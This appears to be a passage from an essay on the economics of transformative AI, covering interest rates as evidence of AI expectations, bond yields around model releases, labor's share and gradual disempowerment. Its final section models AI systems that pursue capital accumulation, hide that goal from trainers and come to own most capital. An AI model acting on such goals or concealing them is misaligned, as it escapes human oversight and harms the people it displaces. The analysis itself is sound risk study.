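A 10 percent chance of extinction barely changes interest rates, and neither does a 10 percent chance of becoming many times richer. The effects are similar because someone who is many times richer values a bond's repayment almost as little as someone who is dead. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Investors could fully agree with that estimate, and no one could tell from interest rates.

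Chow and colleagues also define unaligned AI as AI that causes extinction. People who expected to survive but lose their income to machines would want to save more, which would lower interest rates. Someone using the test could therefore miss this other kind of catastrophe, or even mistake the lower rates for a good sign.

### Objections from theory and from bond prices

The economist Caleb Maresca shows that interest rates could fall even if everyone expected faster growth. In the baseline version of Maresca's model, as described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. If the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds do not share in the gains, they have no reason to save less. An earlier model by Maresca forecast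 an interest rate of 16 percent. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI mostly produced more of today's goods, an extra dollar would soon matter less. But if it led to new products, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years, people might save more to afford them.

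In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

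In the simple model, this means investors became less hopeful or less afraid. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that all 30 releases together would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising that probability, investors must have put it at 2.9 percent or more before ChatGPT came out. That implies a chance of nearly 60 percent over 30 years, which is very hard to believe.

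Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss explanations besides Maresca's. AI might enrich households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Under any of these explanations, yields could fall while expected growth rose. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, did not clearly respond to the same releases, so it is less certain that news about AI moved bond yields.

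Real rates have risen since the early 2020s. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of the US natural rate rose by roughly 1 percentage point between 2020 and 2025. But the four estimates the paper examines fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI news. News about government deficits explains only about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

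Borrowing by AI companies makes the level of interest rates even harder to interpret. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, large technology companies have issued more than $300 billion in bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the effect was similar to increasing the supply of long-term government bonds by more than 10 percent. Such borrowing can raise rates even if the investment it funds never pays off.

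In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Very high real rates would be good evidence that investors expected something drastic, but rates near today's level are good evidence only that most investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction within a few decades.

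### From labor's share to political power

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the future without a sudden takeover. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over these roles one by one, those in charge have less reason to care what most people want.

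Growth models support one step of this argument. If machines become good substitutes for workers, labor's share of income normally falls toward zero, even if wages rise. If that share fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, a government that taxes all income at the same rate would get only 1 percent of its revenue from wages, and could lose all of it with little effect on its budget.

Getting from there to a loss of political power requires several more premises. One is that governments listen to people mainly because they need their labor or taxes. Many governments that live on oil revenue are unresponsive to their citizens, which offers some support for this premise. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, so existing institutions can evidently survive such revenue. Norway's government did, however, still need people to run the country.

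Another premise, which the growth models do not imply, is that most people will own little capital. If every household owned an equal part of the capital stock, labor's share could fall to zero without any increase in inequality. The earlier result that returns on capital exceed economic growth suggests that early owners would become richer relative to everyone else, but taxes or public ownership could prevent that. The argument then depends on whether people would adopt such policies while they still had influence, and whether later governments would keep them. There might be time to adopt them unless σ rises suddenly, since labor's share takes decades to fall in the simulation of Nordhaus's model.

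A high labor share would not guarantee political power either. In the task model, people can do 1 percent of the tasks and still earn two thirds of all income. If only a few specialists could do those tasks, they would receive that income, and everyone else would have no more bargaining power than if labor's share were zero. Labor's share is therefore an imperfect measure of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The number of people who could cause serious disruption by refusing to work would be a more useful measure.

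### Machines with goals of their own

None of the growth models in the three central works includes AI systems that have goals, but goals would be easy to add. Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of the capital stock and reinvest all their earnings from it, while people reinvest only 20 percent of theirs. If capital returns 30 percent a year, the AI systems' capital grows by 30 percent a year and people's by 6 percent. The AI systems own more than half of the capital stock after 23 years. If they start with 0.01 percent of it instead, this takes twice as long.

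An owner who saves more than everyone else can accumulate a growing share of wealth, but this applies to machines only if they have the goal of accumulating capital and nobody stops them. Growth theory can describe the consequences of that goal, but it can't estimate how likely AI systems are to acquire it or to hide it from the people who train them. Any estimate of the probability of an AI takeover therefore has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave.
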